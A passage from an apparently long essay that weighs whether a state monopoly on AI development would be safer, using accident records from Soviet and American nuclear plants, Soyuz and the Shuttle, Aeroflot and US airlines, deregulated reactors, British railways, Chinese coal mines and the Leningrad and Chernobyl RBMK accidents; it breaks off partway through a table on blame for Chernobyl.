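Up to the end of the Soviet Union, there were 12 Soviet accidents and 7 American ones. The joint review does not say how much uranium and plutonium each country processed, so it cannot be used to calculate accident rates. If Soviet plants processed about 1.7 times as much material as American plants, the two rates were equal, and if they processed twice as much, the Soviet rate was lower.

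Even with equal amounts of activity, the gap could be luck. If two countries were equally careful and each of 19 accidents was equally likely to happen in either one, the split would be at least as uneven as 12 to 7 about 36% of the time.

Tonnes of material would be a poor denominator anyway, because many of the accidents happened while workers were recovering uranium or plutonium from scrap, residues or waste, and the same kilogram could pass through the tanks several times. A count of batches or transfers between vessels would be better, but much harder to reconstruct.

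The list therefore cannot show which complex was safer, but it makes an enormous difference in safety unlikely, unless many Soviet accidents are still hidden or Soviet plants handled vastly more material. It is even less useful for comparing monopolies with competitors, because both complexes belonged to states in an arms race.

### Soyuz and the Space Shuttle

Crewed spaceflight has a better denominator for accident rates, since launches are easy to count, but it has had very few accidents. The Soviet Union and then Russia have flown crews in the Soyuz capsule since 1967, and NASA flew the Space Shuttle from 1981 to 2011. Two crews have died in each vehicle. The only cosmonaut on Soyuz 1 died in April 1967, and the three-man crew of Soyuz 11 died returning from a space station in June 1971. The Challenger accident in 1986 and the Columbia accident in 2003 killed seven people each.

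| | Soyuz | Space Shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Crewed flights | About 150 | 135 |
| Flights that killed their crew | 2 | 2 |
| Share of flights lost | 1.3% (0.2% to 4.7%) | 1.5% (0.2% to 5.2%) |
| Deaths | 4 | 14 |
| Deaths per flight | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Seats flown, counting repeat flyers each time | About 400 | About 850 |
| Deaths per seat | 1.0% (0.3% to 2.5%) | 1.6% (0.9% to 2.7%) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which are roughly the true levels of risk that could easily have produced the observed record. Each vehicle's loss record is compatible with a true risk of one loss in 500 flights or one in 25.

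The Shuttle had nearly four times as many deaths per flight mainly because it carried bigger crews. Deaths per seat correct for that, but the intervals in that row are too narrow because they treat each death as a separate event, whereas a crew usually lives or dies together. The Shuttle's 14 deaths came from two accidents, so they should count as two events when judging the vehicle's safety.

With numbers this small, even a large difference in safety can go undetected. Suppose one spacecraft has a 1% risk of loss on each flight and another has a 2% risk. After 150 flights each, there is about a one in three chance that the safer craft will have lost at least as many crews as the other.

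Both fatal Soyuz accidents came early, and Soyuz has since made about 140 flights without a death. That is weak evidence that it is safer than the Shuttle, which lost two crews in 135 flights. If the two vehicles were equally risky and lost two crews between them over those flights, both losses would fall on the Shuttle about a quarter of the time. Starting the count just after the last Soyuz death also favours Soyuz. Rockets carrying Soyuz crews failed in 1975, 1983 and 2018, and all three crews survived. A count of deaths reflects the capsule's protection of those crews but leaves out the rocket failures.

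The figures also cover only deaths in flight. They omit the three Apollo astronauts killed by a fire during a ground test in 1967, and the trainee cosmonaut Valentin Bondarenko, who died in a 1961 fire that the Soviet press did not describe until the 1980s.

A longer record would not settle the argument about centralising AI either. Both vehicles belonged to state agencies with no domestic rival, and Soyuz has flown under two very different governments. Its two losses happened under Soviet secrecy, during or just after the race to the Moon. More than half of its later flights came after the Soviet Union ended, often with foreign astronauts aboard.

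### Aeroflot and its counterparts

Airlines fly so often that their death rates can show differences between countries. But in *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2000), Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang warn against reading too much into the records of single airlines. They also criticise the usual measure, fatal accidents per 100,000 flying hours. Most accidents happen around take-off and landing, so longer flights can improve the figure without making anyone safer. The measure also counts an accident that kills one passenger in 300 the same as one that kills everybody.

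One measure of airline safety is the chance that a passenger will die on a flight chosen at random. Researchers calculate it by adding up the proportion of passengers killed on each flight and dividing the total by the number of flights. Between 1987 and 1996, large US airlines made 44.7 million domestic flights and had 15 accidents that killed passengers. Some of these accidents killed only a few passengers, so together they equalled 6.63 crashes with no survivors. The risk was therefore 6.63 divided by 44.7 million, or about 1 in 6.5 million.

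USAir accounted for more than half of that total with less than a fifth of the flights. Barnett and Wang found that the unluckiest of several equally safe airlines would do as badly by chance about one time in nine. In the decade before, USAir's risk had been about a fifth of that of the other large airlines combined. Ten years and millions of flights were not enough to show that one American airline was more dangerous than the rest, so two lost spacecraft on each side are not enough to rank Soyuz and the Shuttle by safety.

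Aeroflot, the Soviet state monopoly, is easier to judge because the gap is much wider. In *Breaking Up Aeroflot*, a master's thesis at the University of Colorado, Dempsey (2022) calculated deaths per million passengers from accident archives and international aviation statistics. The table compares his figures with Barnett and Wang's for large US airlines and with worldwide figures from a later study by Barnett. All the figures are deaths per million passengers or flights, and the periods they cover overlap only roughly.

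| Decade | Soviet Union | World | Large US airlines, domestic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 4.6 (1971–75) | 2.9 (1968–77) | No figure |
| 1980s | 2.2 (1986–90) | 1.3 (1978–87) | 0.1 (1977–86) |
| 1990s | Not applicable | 0.8 (1988–97) | 0.15 (1987–96) |

Soviet flying became about twice as safe in 15 years without any domestic competition, while the world as a whole improved at a similar or faster pace. Aeroflot's death rate was about 1.6 times the world's in the 1970s and between 1.7 and 2.9 times the world's in the late 1980s. It was about 14 times the rate of the large US airlines of 1987 to 1996. Aeroflot carried about 125 million passengers in 1988, which implies about 275 deaths a year at its own rate for the period and about 20 at the American rate.

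Some of the fourteenfold gap comes from how the figures were compiled, though that could hardly explain most of it. Dempsey's death count includes crew but his passenger count does not, which raises the Soviet rate slightly. His death count may also include crashes on other kinds of civil flight, since Aeroflot's fleet did crop dusting, firefighting and ambulance work. The American figure covers only scheduled jets.

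Soviet secrecy biases the record in the other direction by hiding accidents. Newspapers normally ignored a crash on a domestic route unless foreigners or famous people had died in it, and full accounts appeared only from the late 1980s, as the country became more open. When an airliner hit maintenance vehicles on the runway at Omsk in 1984 and 178 people died, the authorities kept the details secret for years. Barnett and Wang left the former Soviet Union out of their worldwide comparison for 1987 to 1996 because they could not get complete data. A report in the same journal issue as their paper recorded no fatal accidents in Russian regular passenger or charter flying in 1999.

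If some Soviet crashes are still missing from the archives, the real rate was higher than Dempsey's figures. The Soviet airline monopoly was probably much more dangerous than the competing American airlines and more dangerous than the world average.

According to MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimate that the risk of death in 2018 to 2022 was 1 in 13.7 million boardings worldwide and about 1 in 80 million in the two safest groups of countries. The worldwide risk was about 39 times lower than in 1968 to 1977, having roughly halved every decade. The safest group includes the United States and the European Union, where many private airlines compete, and China, whose largest airlines are state-owned.

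### Wealth, hidden accidents and rare catastrophes

The comparison between Aeroflot and American airlines mixes the effects of monopoly with those of geography and money. Many of Aeroflot's runways were short, some were unpaved, and hardly any Soviet airports had ground equipment that met international standards. Dempsey reports that Soviet pilots trained for about four years, compared with a few months of initial training in the West, because they had to land at primitive airports in all kinds of weather. So the monopoly did spend on safety, but partly to make up for weak infrastructure.

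Similarly, Barnett and Reig Torra found that passengers in the least safe group of countries, most of them poorer, were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as those in the safest group. The Flight Safety Foundation study also found higher risks in some parts of the world for every airline that flew there, whatever its home country. An airline's record therefore depends partly on the airports and air traffic control it uses, which it may be unable to change. Barnett credits the long improvement in safety to technology such as collision-avoidance systems, extensive training, and public bodies such as the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Transportation Safety Board.

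Hidden accidents make a secretive organisation look safer than it was, so the Soviet nuclear counts are minimums. If such an organisation has a slightly better record than an open one, that is weak evidence that it was safer. One with a worse record, as Aeroflot had, was probably even less safe than the record suggests.

When deaths are rare, researchers can count precursor events instead, but these may not track the risk of death. Precursor events are faults or near misses that did little harm but show how a serious accident could happen. Barnett and Wang compared major US jet airlines' rates of non-fatal events with their passengers' risk of death from January 1990 to March 1996. The correlation was −0.10 for minor incidents and −0.34 for serious non-fatal accidents, so airlines with more non-fatal events tended to have a somewhat lower risk of death.

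A similar pattern appeared over time. Major US airlines reported incidents and accidents about twice as often per flight in the mid-1980s as in the early 1970s, yet their passengers' risk of death fell by two-thirds. With so few airlines, the correlations could be due to chance, but they give no reason to rank organisations by the number of faults they report. An organisation that reports many faults may be looking harder for them. Barnett and Wang still think safety staff should learn everything they can from such events.

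Counts of small accidents can also miss the worst ones. The table of criticality accidents shows none anywhere in the 1980s, the decade of Chernobyl, because McLaughlin and colleagues leave out large power reactors. Vargo's list leaves out a 1985 reactor accident at Chazhma Bay, where the Soviet navy was refuelling a submarine. Neither includes the 1957 explosion of a waste tank near Kyshtym in the Urals, which forced 10,180 people to leave the area but was chemical, not a chain reaction. The Soviet nuclear industry looks only moderately worse than the American one when judged by deaths in processing plants, but that measure leaves out most of the harm it did.

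Airline figures have the same problem on a smaller scale. In the two safest groups of countries, 153 passengers died from 2018 to 2022, 123 of them on one China Eastern flight. In December 2024, a Jeju Air crash in South Korea, which belongs to one of those groups, killed 179 people, more than the two groups' total for those five years.

A good record is weak evidence of safety for a technology whose worst accident might be irreversible. A project with a 1% chance of catastrophe each year would have about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. Even at 5% a year, the chance would be about 60%.

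## What happened to safety when ownership or competition changed

Aeroflot had a monopoly, but it also had worse runways than American airlines, so comparing their safety records cannot fully separate the effects of the two. A better test is a natural experiment, in which a change in law or ownership affected some operators and not others. The unaffected group shows roughly what would have happened without the change.

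Researchers often analyse such cases with a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a group of reactors has ten emergency shutdowns a year before their owners sell them and six afterwards, while unsold reactors go from nine to seven over the same period. Shutdowns fell by four at the sold reactors and by two at the others, so the estimated effect of the sale is two fewer shutdowns a year. The two groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes that without the sale they would have changed by the same amount. Nobody can check this assumption directly, though similar trends before the sale make it more believable.

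### Reactors sold into competitive markets

Until the late 1990s, price-regulated utilities owned all of America's commercial reactors. Most had a local monopoly and charged prices that covered their costs plus a return on investment. Many states then opened electricity generation to competition, and utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent producers, which sold power at wholesale market prices. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found that operating performance rose by 10% with these changes, mainly because reactors spent less time shut down.

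Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, used difference-in-differences to compare the sold reactors with the rest and found that safety improved after the sales, although some policymakers had feared that the new owners would neglect it. Sold reactors had fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions, and fewer "initiating events", which are unplanned changes in power that point to a malfunction. Their workers also received less radiation. Hausman describes the estimates as noisy, because such events are rare, but they held up when she changed the details of the analysis.

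Her explanation is that shutdowns cost a competitive owner more. A reactor is expensive to build and cheap to run, so when it stops, its owner loses the revenue and saves very little. At a wholesale price of $60 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns about $1.4 million a day. A utility whose prices were set to cover its costs could pass much of the loss on to its customers, so it had less reason to improve maintenance.

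This incentive works best against faults that stop the plant. It does little to prevent a rare catastrophe that would mostly harm other people, and it might tempt an owner to keep running a plant despite a fault that had not yet stopped it. The radiation figures are also ambiguous. Workers receive much of their dose during refuelling and maintenance, so shorter shutdowns could lower that dose without making an accident less likely.

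Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the evidence on initiating events, which they define as unplanned emergency shutdowns. After they corrected what they saw as problems in the data and methods, the effect of the sales was much smaller and less statistically significant. It was not significant when they used only data from before 2008 or left out 2008 and 2009. An effect that depends on two years of data could easily be due to chance or to something else that happened in those years. Hausman (2019) replied to their criticisms in a two-page *Comment* in the same issue.

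Lei and Tsai's result casts doubt on the claim that the sales made reactors safer, at least as measured by shutdowns. These data still don't support fears of a serious decline in safety, but they are too noisy to rule out a small change in either direction.

Davis and Wolfram point out that the industry also consolidated during the sales, and the three largest companies ended up with a third of American nuclear capacity. Before the sales, most utilities had owned only one or two reactors. The sold reactors therefore faced more market pressure but often belonged to companies with more reactors and more experience, and either change could have affected safety. The comparison is also weak evidence about state ownership, because most of the reactors went from one private owner to another.

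Hausman warns against reading the result as an argument for less regulation. Her explanation relies on a strong safety regulator that can close a plant it considers unsafe, and she thinks the result might not hold if the rules became less strict. Without the threat of closure, an unsafe plant could keep earning money until it had an accident. Owners also have limited liability for a catastrophe, so their incentive to prevent one is too weak, as in Shavell's argument about firms that cannot afford the damages. She adds that an owner who expects to close a plant soon may skip repairs, because it has few future profits to protect.

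These caveats matter for AI because a dangerous AI system could be reliable, popular and profitable, so its developer might not withdraw it unless somebody had the authority to require it.

### American airlines after 1978

Until 1978, a federal agency called the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled the fares and routes of American airlines. Congress then opened both to competition, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) continued to write and enforce the safety rules. The change affected the whole industry at once, so researchers had no unaffected American airlines to use as a comparison. They have mostly compared accident rates after 1978 with the earlier trend, which is a weaker test.

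Rose (1991), in *Fear of Flying?*, reviewed this research and found little sign that deregulation had interrupted the long improvement in safety. Accident rates after 1978 were close to what the 1955–77 trend predicted. A passenger's risk of death on a domestic jet flight fell from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86. Since the risk was already falling, these figures cannot show that competition made flying safer. Rose also noted that accident rates from 1987 to 1990 were slightly above the trend, though four years were too few to tell whether this was more than chance.

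The causes of accidents suggest that established airlines did not respond to competition by neglecting maintenance, which should have raised the share of accidents caused by equipment failure. Between 1970–78 and 1979–85, accidents that began with equipment failure fell by 71% at these airlines, while accidents of all kinds fell by 54%. A separate study found that after deregulation airlines sent jet engines to the maintenance shop less often, which apparently saved money, but the engines were no more likely to shut down.

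The airlines that entered the market after 1978 had a worse safety record on some measures, as the table of figures from Rose's review shows.

| Measure, 1979 to the mid-1980s | Established airlines | New airlines |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger's risk of death per flight | 1 in 11.8 million | 1 in 870,000 |
| Fatal accidents per million flights | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Accidents from pilot error per million flights | 0.16 | 0.60 |

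The first row depends on only three fatal accidents, one at each of three new airlines. The other 16 new airlines in that comparison had no passenger deaths. The risk of 1 in 870,000 implies that the group made at most about 2.6 million flights. If the new airlines had been as safe as the established ones, the chance of three or more fatal accidents in that many flights would have been about one in fifty. So the difference was probably not just luck, though its size is very uncertain.

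When researchers counted all accidents, including those that killed nobody, the new airlines did no worse than established ones, and by one estimate their accident rate was less than half as high. Closer FAA scrutiny of newcomers may explain this. The comparison also depends on which airlines count as new. Some lists include World Airlines, which had two accidents and a very high rate per flight, because it had just begun scheduled flights between states, but it had flown charters for years before 1978.

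Rose (1990) found in *Profitability and Product Quality* that airlines with more flying experience had fewer fatal accidents, other things being equal. Competition might therefore reduce safety by bringing in inexperienced operators, even if existing ones become no more careless. Centralising AI would keep newcomers out, but a new state laboratory would also be inexperienced unless it took over staff and methods from existing companies.

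In 1978, the year Congress deregulated fares, the FAA tightened its safety rules for small commuter airlines, raising standards for pilots, training and maintenance. These airlines' passenger death rate fell by more than half between 1970–78 and 1979–85. Most of the decline was in deaths from accidents caused by equipment failure, pilot error or weather, which the new rules were meant to prevent. This is some evidence that the rules helped, but accidents at the large jet airlines also fell by about half over the same years, so the rules cannot explain all of the improvement.

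### Profits, targets and the cost of a crash

Competition might also harm safety by reducing the money available for it. Rose compared the accidents of 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 with each airline's operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating costs) the year before. When the margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, the accident rate the following year was about 7.4% lower. At the rates of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million flights instead of 3.42.

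The effect is small, and in Rose's basic analysis it fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. It became larger and clearer when she compared each airline with its own record in other years. That makes it harder to argue that the effect only reflects some airlines having managers who were better at both making money and avoiding accidents.

The link between profit and safety seemed strongest at smaller airlines, and the very largest showed no clear link. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the FAA may watch them more closely. If the second explanation is right, inspection can stop financial trouble from turning into accidents. She does not judge deregulation from these findings, because that would require knowing how much it had reduced profits and whether airlines had previously been spending too little or too much on safety.

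More recent research suggests that poorer airlines are not always more dangerous. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* reports that Madsen studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found they were safest when their finances were much better or much worse than in the recent past. Accidents were most likely when profits were close to the airline's target, and the likelihood fell by 7% for every 10% that profits differed from it. Madsen suspects that managers cut back on safety, perhaps without realising it, when a small saving would let them reach the target.

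If Madsen is right, the danger comes from having a goal just within reach. A state project could face the same danger when it is close to meeting a launch date or keeping a promise to a president, even if it has no competitors and plenty of money.

Competition can improve safety if customers abandon a careless company. Research in Rose's review found that before 1978, a fatal crash had virtually no effect on demand for an airline's flights. Between 1978 and 1985, an airline lost the equivalent of 10% to 15% of one month's traffic over the four months after a fatal crash. This fits the idea that competition gives passengers other airlines to choose, but the estimate comes from only 13 accidents and is barely statistically significant.

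Airlines' share prices fell only slightly after fatal crashes. Across 62 fatal crashes of passenger flights between 1962 and 1985, the airline's shares fell by an average of about 1.3% on the first day of trading after the crash, and the average loss over two days was about $12 million in 1990 dollars. Insurance covered most of the direct costs of a crash. Another study found that after crashes caused by pilot error, higher insurance premiums explained between a third and a half of the fall in an airline's value.

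Aircraft manufacturers may lose more market value when the regulator steps in. In May 1979, an American Airlines DC-10 crashed in Chicago and killed 273 people. McDonnell Douglas, the manufacturer, lost about 10% of its market value in four days and another 10% when the FAA grounded every DC-10. Ten years later, a DC-10 crashed at Sioux City, and early reports blamed the design of its hydraulic system, but the company's shares moved no more than the rest of the market. Rose thinks investors in 1979 may have been reacting more to the FAA's intervention than to any damage to the manufacturer's reputation. Later estimates of the 1979 loss vary widely with the dates chosen, so the case is suggestive at best.

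### Railways and the risks of reorganisation

Britain privatised its state railway in the mid-1990s, splitting British Rail into a company that owned the track and many others that ran trains. In a 2007 paper, transport safety specialist Andrew Evans compared the accident record after privatisation with the trend under British Rail and found no evidence that privatisation had made the railway less safe. As with American airlines, the comparison was with an earlier trend, and government safety inspectors stayed in place throughout.

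Serious failures still occurred under the new system despite its good average safety record. In October 2000, a rail broke up under a train at Hatfield, killing four people. Engineers already knew that the rail was cracked, and a replacement was lying beside the track. The track company relied on contractors for maintenance, so responsibility for the repair was spread across several organisations. One accident of this size barely affects a statistical trend, but investigators can learn a lot from it.

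Vicki Bier of the University of Wisconsin and her colleagues studied deregulation in American aviation, American railways and Britain's nuclear industry to see what American nuclear plants should expect. According to edie's *New report reveals energy deregulation will not necessarily cause nuclear danger*, they found no widespread safety lapses. Air and rail safety improved in the long run after deregulation, and competitive pressure sometimes led companies to invest more in maintenance. Their main worry was the speed of change, because rapid job cuts, mergers and acquisitions can make the transition dangerous by leaving people with unfamiliar duties and unclear responsibilities.

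Their warning applies to centralisation as well as to deregulation. Combining several AI companies into a national project would be a large and probably hurried merger. It might drive away some of the people who understood each company's systems, and the disruption could come just when the technology was becoming most dangerous. Every change described so far introduced more competition or private ownership, and moving in the other direction might not have the opposite effect on safety.

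### Does tougher scrutiny make operators safer?

The regulation of American reactors changed greatly, as did their ownership. Until 1975, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics accused it of hiding engineers' doubts and intimidating staff who disagreed, and Congress moved safety regulation to a separate body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). By then, a 1971 court ruling and growing public opposition had made licensing much slower. Operating licences granted before the ruling had taken 21 months on average, while applications filed after it took 82.

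In *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, Benson (2022) asked whether the longer reviews had led to safer reactors. He counted the reports that 115 reactors filed with the NRC between 1984 and 2020 about events such as unplanned shutdowns, failed safety systems and radioactive releases above the legal limit. Reactors that took 1% longer to get an operating licence filed about 0.4% fewer reports, after adjusting for age, size and other characteristics. An increase in licensing time from 21 to 82 months would imply about 42% fewer reports.

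Benson also tested five other measures of licensing, including the time taken to get a construction permit and the number of documents filed by state governments that took part in the proceedings. None was clearly linked to later safety. Testing six measures gives a fair chance of finding one false pattern, but the link with operating licences is too strong for that to be a likely explanation.

A bigger problem is that long reviews were not assigned at random. Utilities often built a plant while the regulator was reviewing it, and some slowed construction because they were short of money or expected less demand for electricity. The extra time might have let them correct construction faults or train operators, however demanding the regulator was. The link held when Benson controlled for construction time and cost, but he does not claim to have shown that longer reviews caused the improvement.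 Any effect would also be small compared with the general trend. A typical reactor filed about five reports a month in the mid-1980s, and has filed about one every three months since 2001.

All these counts rely on operators to report their own problems. *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety* explains that French plant managers must declare safety incidents to the regulator, but some incidents go undetected, and a manager whose salary depends on a good record has a reason not to declare them. If Benson's long reviews made operators more willing to report, he would have underestimated the benefit, but if they taught operators how to avoid filing reports, he would have overestimated it.

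A regulator may also treat public and private operators differently. In a 2016 study, the political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared how the two comply with the US Clean Air Act and Safe Drinking Water Act. Publicly owned facilities broke the laws significantly more often than private ones and were less likely to be penalised for it. Konisky and Teodoro argue that fines work less well on a public body because it has no profits to protect and can use its political connections to resist.

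This evidence concerns pollution and drinking water, where a violation is much less serious than a nuclear accident, and public and private facilities differ in more than ownership. It still bears directly on a state AI project. A regulator would be trying to discipline another part of its own government, possibly one with the president's support. Fines would mostly move public money from one budget to another. The regulator would need the power to stop the work, and the government would have to let it use that power when a rival country seemed close behind.

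### Competition with weak inspectors

Safety inspectors continued to oversee American reactors, American airlines and British railways after competition arrived. Inspectors from the rest of the nuclear industry also checked the American nuclear plants. Studies of these industries therefore support only the claim that adding competition under an active regulator did not make them measurably less safe. They are weak evidence about competition without a regulator, and they measure common faults and accidents better than rare catastrophes.

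Competition among inspectors can weaken inspection. In New York State, car owners choose which private garage will test their vehicle's emissions. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Victor Bennett and three co-authors, 2013) analysed 28 million of these tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates, and they were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Competition gave garages a reason to pass cars illegally, because drivers wanted a pass and the pollution harmed other people.

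From the 1980s, the Chinese government allowed small township and village coal mines, many of them privately run, to compete with the large state mines, while inspection was weak across the industry. According to Tim Wright's *The Political Economy of Coal Mine Disasters in China* (2004), the small mines had several times as many deaths per tonne of coal as the state mines. Many operated illegally, and some of the local officials who were supposed to close dangerous mines owned shares in them.

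Weak regulation was only one reason for the difference. The small mines also had less money and machinery, and they used more workers to dig each tonne of coal, which put more people at risk for the same output. Still, this is the clearest case here of a state-owned industry being safer than its private competitors, and it counts against any general rule that competition is safer. Those competitors were small, poor and barely inspected, whereas American airlines were large companies under a regulator that could ground their aircraft.

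AI companies are much richer than village coal mines, but the government has less established authority over them than the FAA has over airlines. Private auditors would not necessarily solve this problem. If developers could choose among competing auditors, the auditors would have the same reason to be lenient as the New York garages had. A government could reduce that pressure by assigning the auditors itself and paying them from a common fund, so that a developer could not switch auditors after a bad report.

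## Soviet secret programmes: how hidden accidents were repeated

China's village coal mines had many competitors and few inspectors. The Soviet nuclear and rocket programmes had no commercial competitors or independent inspectors, and the government hid their accidents. Accident counts cannot show how much this secrecy mattered, but for a few accidents investigators have worked out who knew about a fault, who did not, and whether it did harm again. The best documented case is the RBMK, a type of power reactor. One suffered serious fuel damage near Leningrad in 1975, and another exploded at Chernobyl in 1986.

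### What was wrong with the RBMK

An RBMK reactor uses graphite to slow down neutrons, which helps them split more uranium, and water to carry away the heat. The water also absorbs some neutrons. When it boils into steam it absorbs fewer, so the chain reaction speeds up, and the extra heat makes more steam.

Physicists measure this effect in units of β, the small share of neutrons that the fuel releases after a delay. The delay gives people and machines time to control a reactor. If reactivity (the tendency of the chain reaction to grow) rises more than 1β above the steady level, the reaction can grow without the delayed neutrons, and power can multiply in a fraction of a second.

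The International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, is the main technical account. It includes a 1991 report by a Soviet commission under Nikolai Shteynberg. According to the commission, the designers had calculated that if the core lost its water, reactivity would rise by 2β and then fall until the reactor shut down. Calculations in the 1980s gave a rise of 5β, which meant a runaway reaction.

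The control rods added a second danger. A length of graphite hung below the neutron-absorbing part of each rod and kept water out of the channel while the absorber was raised. With the rod fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the seven-metre core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. When the rod started down, the graphite pushed this water out, and the reaction in the bottom of the core briefly sped up. Full insertion took 18 seconds.

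This mattered more if fewer rods were already partly in the core when somebody pressed the emergency button. With the equivalent of 30 rods in the core, an emergency shutdown worked well. With 15, it was weak for the first six seconds. With seven, it made the reaction grow for the first eight seconds.

### Leningrad, 1975

Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina (2024) reconstruct the earlier accident in *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)*, mostly from the memoirs of plant workers. On the night of 30 November 1975, operators were taking one of the first reactor's two turbines out of service for repair. An operator disconnected the wrong generator, and the protection system shut the reactor down.

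A reactor that has just stopped builds up xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons and takes a day or two to decay. The crew chose to restart without waiting, which meant pulling out control rods to overcome the xenon. Mikhail Karrask, the senior engineer at the controls, had to withdraw almost all the hand-operated rods, leaving fewer than the eight that the rules required. On his second attempt the reactor restarted, but only in a small region around one fuel channel, and that region produced most of the power. The fuel overheated and the channel burst. When an alarm showed moisture in the graphite, Karrask shut the reactor down.

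Workers later removed nearly a hundred fuel assemblies. Estimates of the radioactivity released range from 137,000 to 1.5 million curies. Yusov and colleagues write that nobody warned the local population, but Digges reports in *The curious, secretive case of the Kursk II nuclear power plant* that radio and television told people to stay indoors. He adds that the details remain classified.

The crew had ordinary reasons to avoid a stoppage. Two hours offline could mean losing more than a million kilowatt-hours of output, and operators expected to lose their bonuses if they missed the plan. Vitaly Abakumov, a junior engineer on the shift, says that Karrask adjusted sensor readings to bypass a system that was limiting the power, and members of the official investigation described finding the same trick. Karrask thought the crew deserved awards for preventing something worse. Both men had reputations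 to defend, so their accounts are better evidence of what the crew did than of who was to blame.

### What the other plants learned

The Soviet nuclear industry did not behave as one organisation. The Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which made nuclear weapons, ran the Leningrad plant. The Ministry of Power ran Chernobyl and was preparing to start RBMKs there and at Kursk. *Producing Power* (Schmid, 2015) draws on interviews with industry veterans and on Russian archives to trace the history of these organisations before the Chernobyl accident. Reviewing the book, the historian Wellerstein highlights its account of two cultures with different styles and concerns: the physicists and engineers of the secretive weapons complex, and the planners and operators who managed the country's energy supply.

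The weapons ministry investigated the Leningrad accident itself, excluding the power ministry's staff from the inquiry and barring them from reading its papers. Vitaly Borets, a trainee from Chernobyl, went to the Leningrad control room the day after the accident and asked to see the shift log, but the plant's director had forbidden staff to share such information with power ministry employees. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in the burst channel.

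The weapons ministry's experts knew of the danger. In May 1976, a commission the ministry had set up called for a check of whether the emergency system could handle the surge in reactivity that steam could cause. The Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's scientific manager, wanted an additional, faster shutdown system, but plants received one only after 1986. Shteynberg's commission concluded that the people running RBMKs never learned the real causes of the Leningrad accident. The government approved the technical design for Chernobyl's third and fourth reactors on 1 December 1975, the day after the Leningrad accident.

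Some of the lessons were passed on, but without the reasons for them. After 1975, the operating rules required a crew to shut the reactor down if it had fewer than the equivalent of 15 rods in the core. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the fatal test at Chernobyl, wrote in *How it was* that the plant's staff thought this rule was for keeping power evenly spread across the core. They did not know that the emergency shutdown also depended on it.

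No alarm sounded in the control room when the number of rods fell too low. The computer that calculated the number was about 50 metres from the operator's console and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce an answer. On the day before the accident, the Chernobyl crew ran the reactor with the minimum number of rods or fewer for more than six hours.

On 9 September 1982 a fuel channel broke in Chernobyl's first reactor during a trial run after an overhaul. The KGB informed Moscow the next day in a secret message marked urgent, *On the Emergency at Chernobyl NPP* (1982). INSAG counts this accident and the one at Leningrad as early signs of major weaknesses in RBMKs. In late 1983, engineers starting up a new RBMK at Ignalina in Lithuania found that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the reaction. Tests at Chernobyl's fourth reactor, which later exploded, showed the same effect. The Kurchatov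 Institute warned that December that an emergency shutdown at half power might make matters worse.

In February 1984 the chief designer wrote to other organisations and to every RBMK plant, proposing that operators should never fully withdraw more than 150 of the 211 rods. Secrecy therefore does not explain why nobody put the limit into the operating rules. Many people apparently thought the dangerous conditions would never arise, and the matter was forgotten. The proposal was also poorly thought out, since a crew could have obeyed it with the equivalent of only three to five rods in the core.

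### Chernobyl, 1986

On 25 April 1986, the crew of the fourth reactor prepared to test whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. They planned to run the test at 700 megawatts of heat or more. Just after midnight the power fell to about 30 megawatts, for reasons that investigators never fully established, and xenon built up. As at Leningrad, the operators pulled out control rods to recover. They reached 200 megawatts with the equivalent of about eight rods in the core, and went ahead with the test.

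The test began at 1:23:04. Shteynberg's commission found that for the next 36 seconds no instrument reading required intervention. Then the senior reactor engineer pressed the emergency button, and nobody knows for certain why. The descending rods increased the reaction in the lower core, steam increased it further, and fuel began to break apart. One set of calculations put the power 6.5 seconds later at either 31 or 64 times its starting level, depending on small differences in the initial conditions. Fuel channels ruptured, which lifted the reactor's cover plate and jammed the rods about halfway down.

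In both accidents, the crew lost power unexpectedly, withdrew too many rods to overcome xenon, and carried on to finish a job. The accidents differed at shutdown, when Leningrad's emergency system worked. Abakumov thinks the Leningrad reactor's physics, not the crew's skill, prevented a larger accident, because the rods could not have set off a large enough steam effect.

Yusov and colleagues think that openness might have prevented the Chernobyl disaster. An operator who knew that the emergency button could increase the power would have had a strong reason not to withdraw so many control rods. But the Leningrad crew knowingly broke a limit on rods, and the Chernobyl crew also broke theirs, so disclosing the Leningrad accident alone might have changed little. Telling operators what the rods could do would probably have mattered more, and the designers failed to do that even after 1983, when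 they were writing to the plants about the problem.

### How the blame shifted

Four months after the accident, Soviet specialists told an IAEA meeting in Vienna that it was caused by an extremely unlikely combination of rule violations by the operators. The IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1, which the Soviet team and the agency's advisory group, INSAG, prepared and agreed jointly, largely accepted this account. Six years later, INSAG withdrew or qualified most of the specific charges against the operators.

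| Charge against the operators in 1986 | INSAG's view in 1992 |
|---|---|
| They ran the reactor below 700 megawatts, which the rules forbade | No such rule existed; INSAG had relied on what Soviet experts told it in conversation |
| They disconnected the emergency cooling system | The rules allowed this with permission; it did not affect the accident, though leaving it off for 11 hours was careless |
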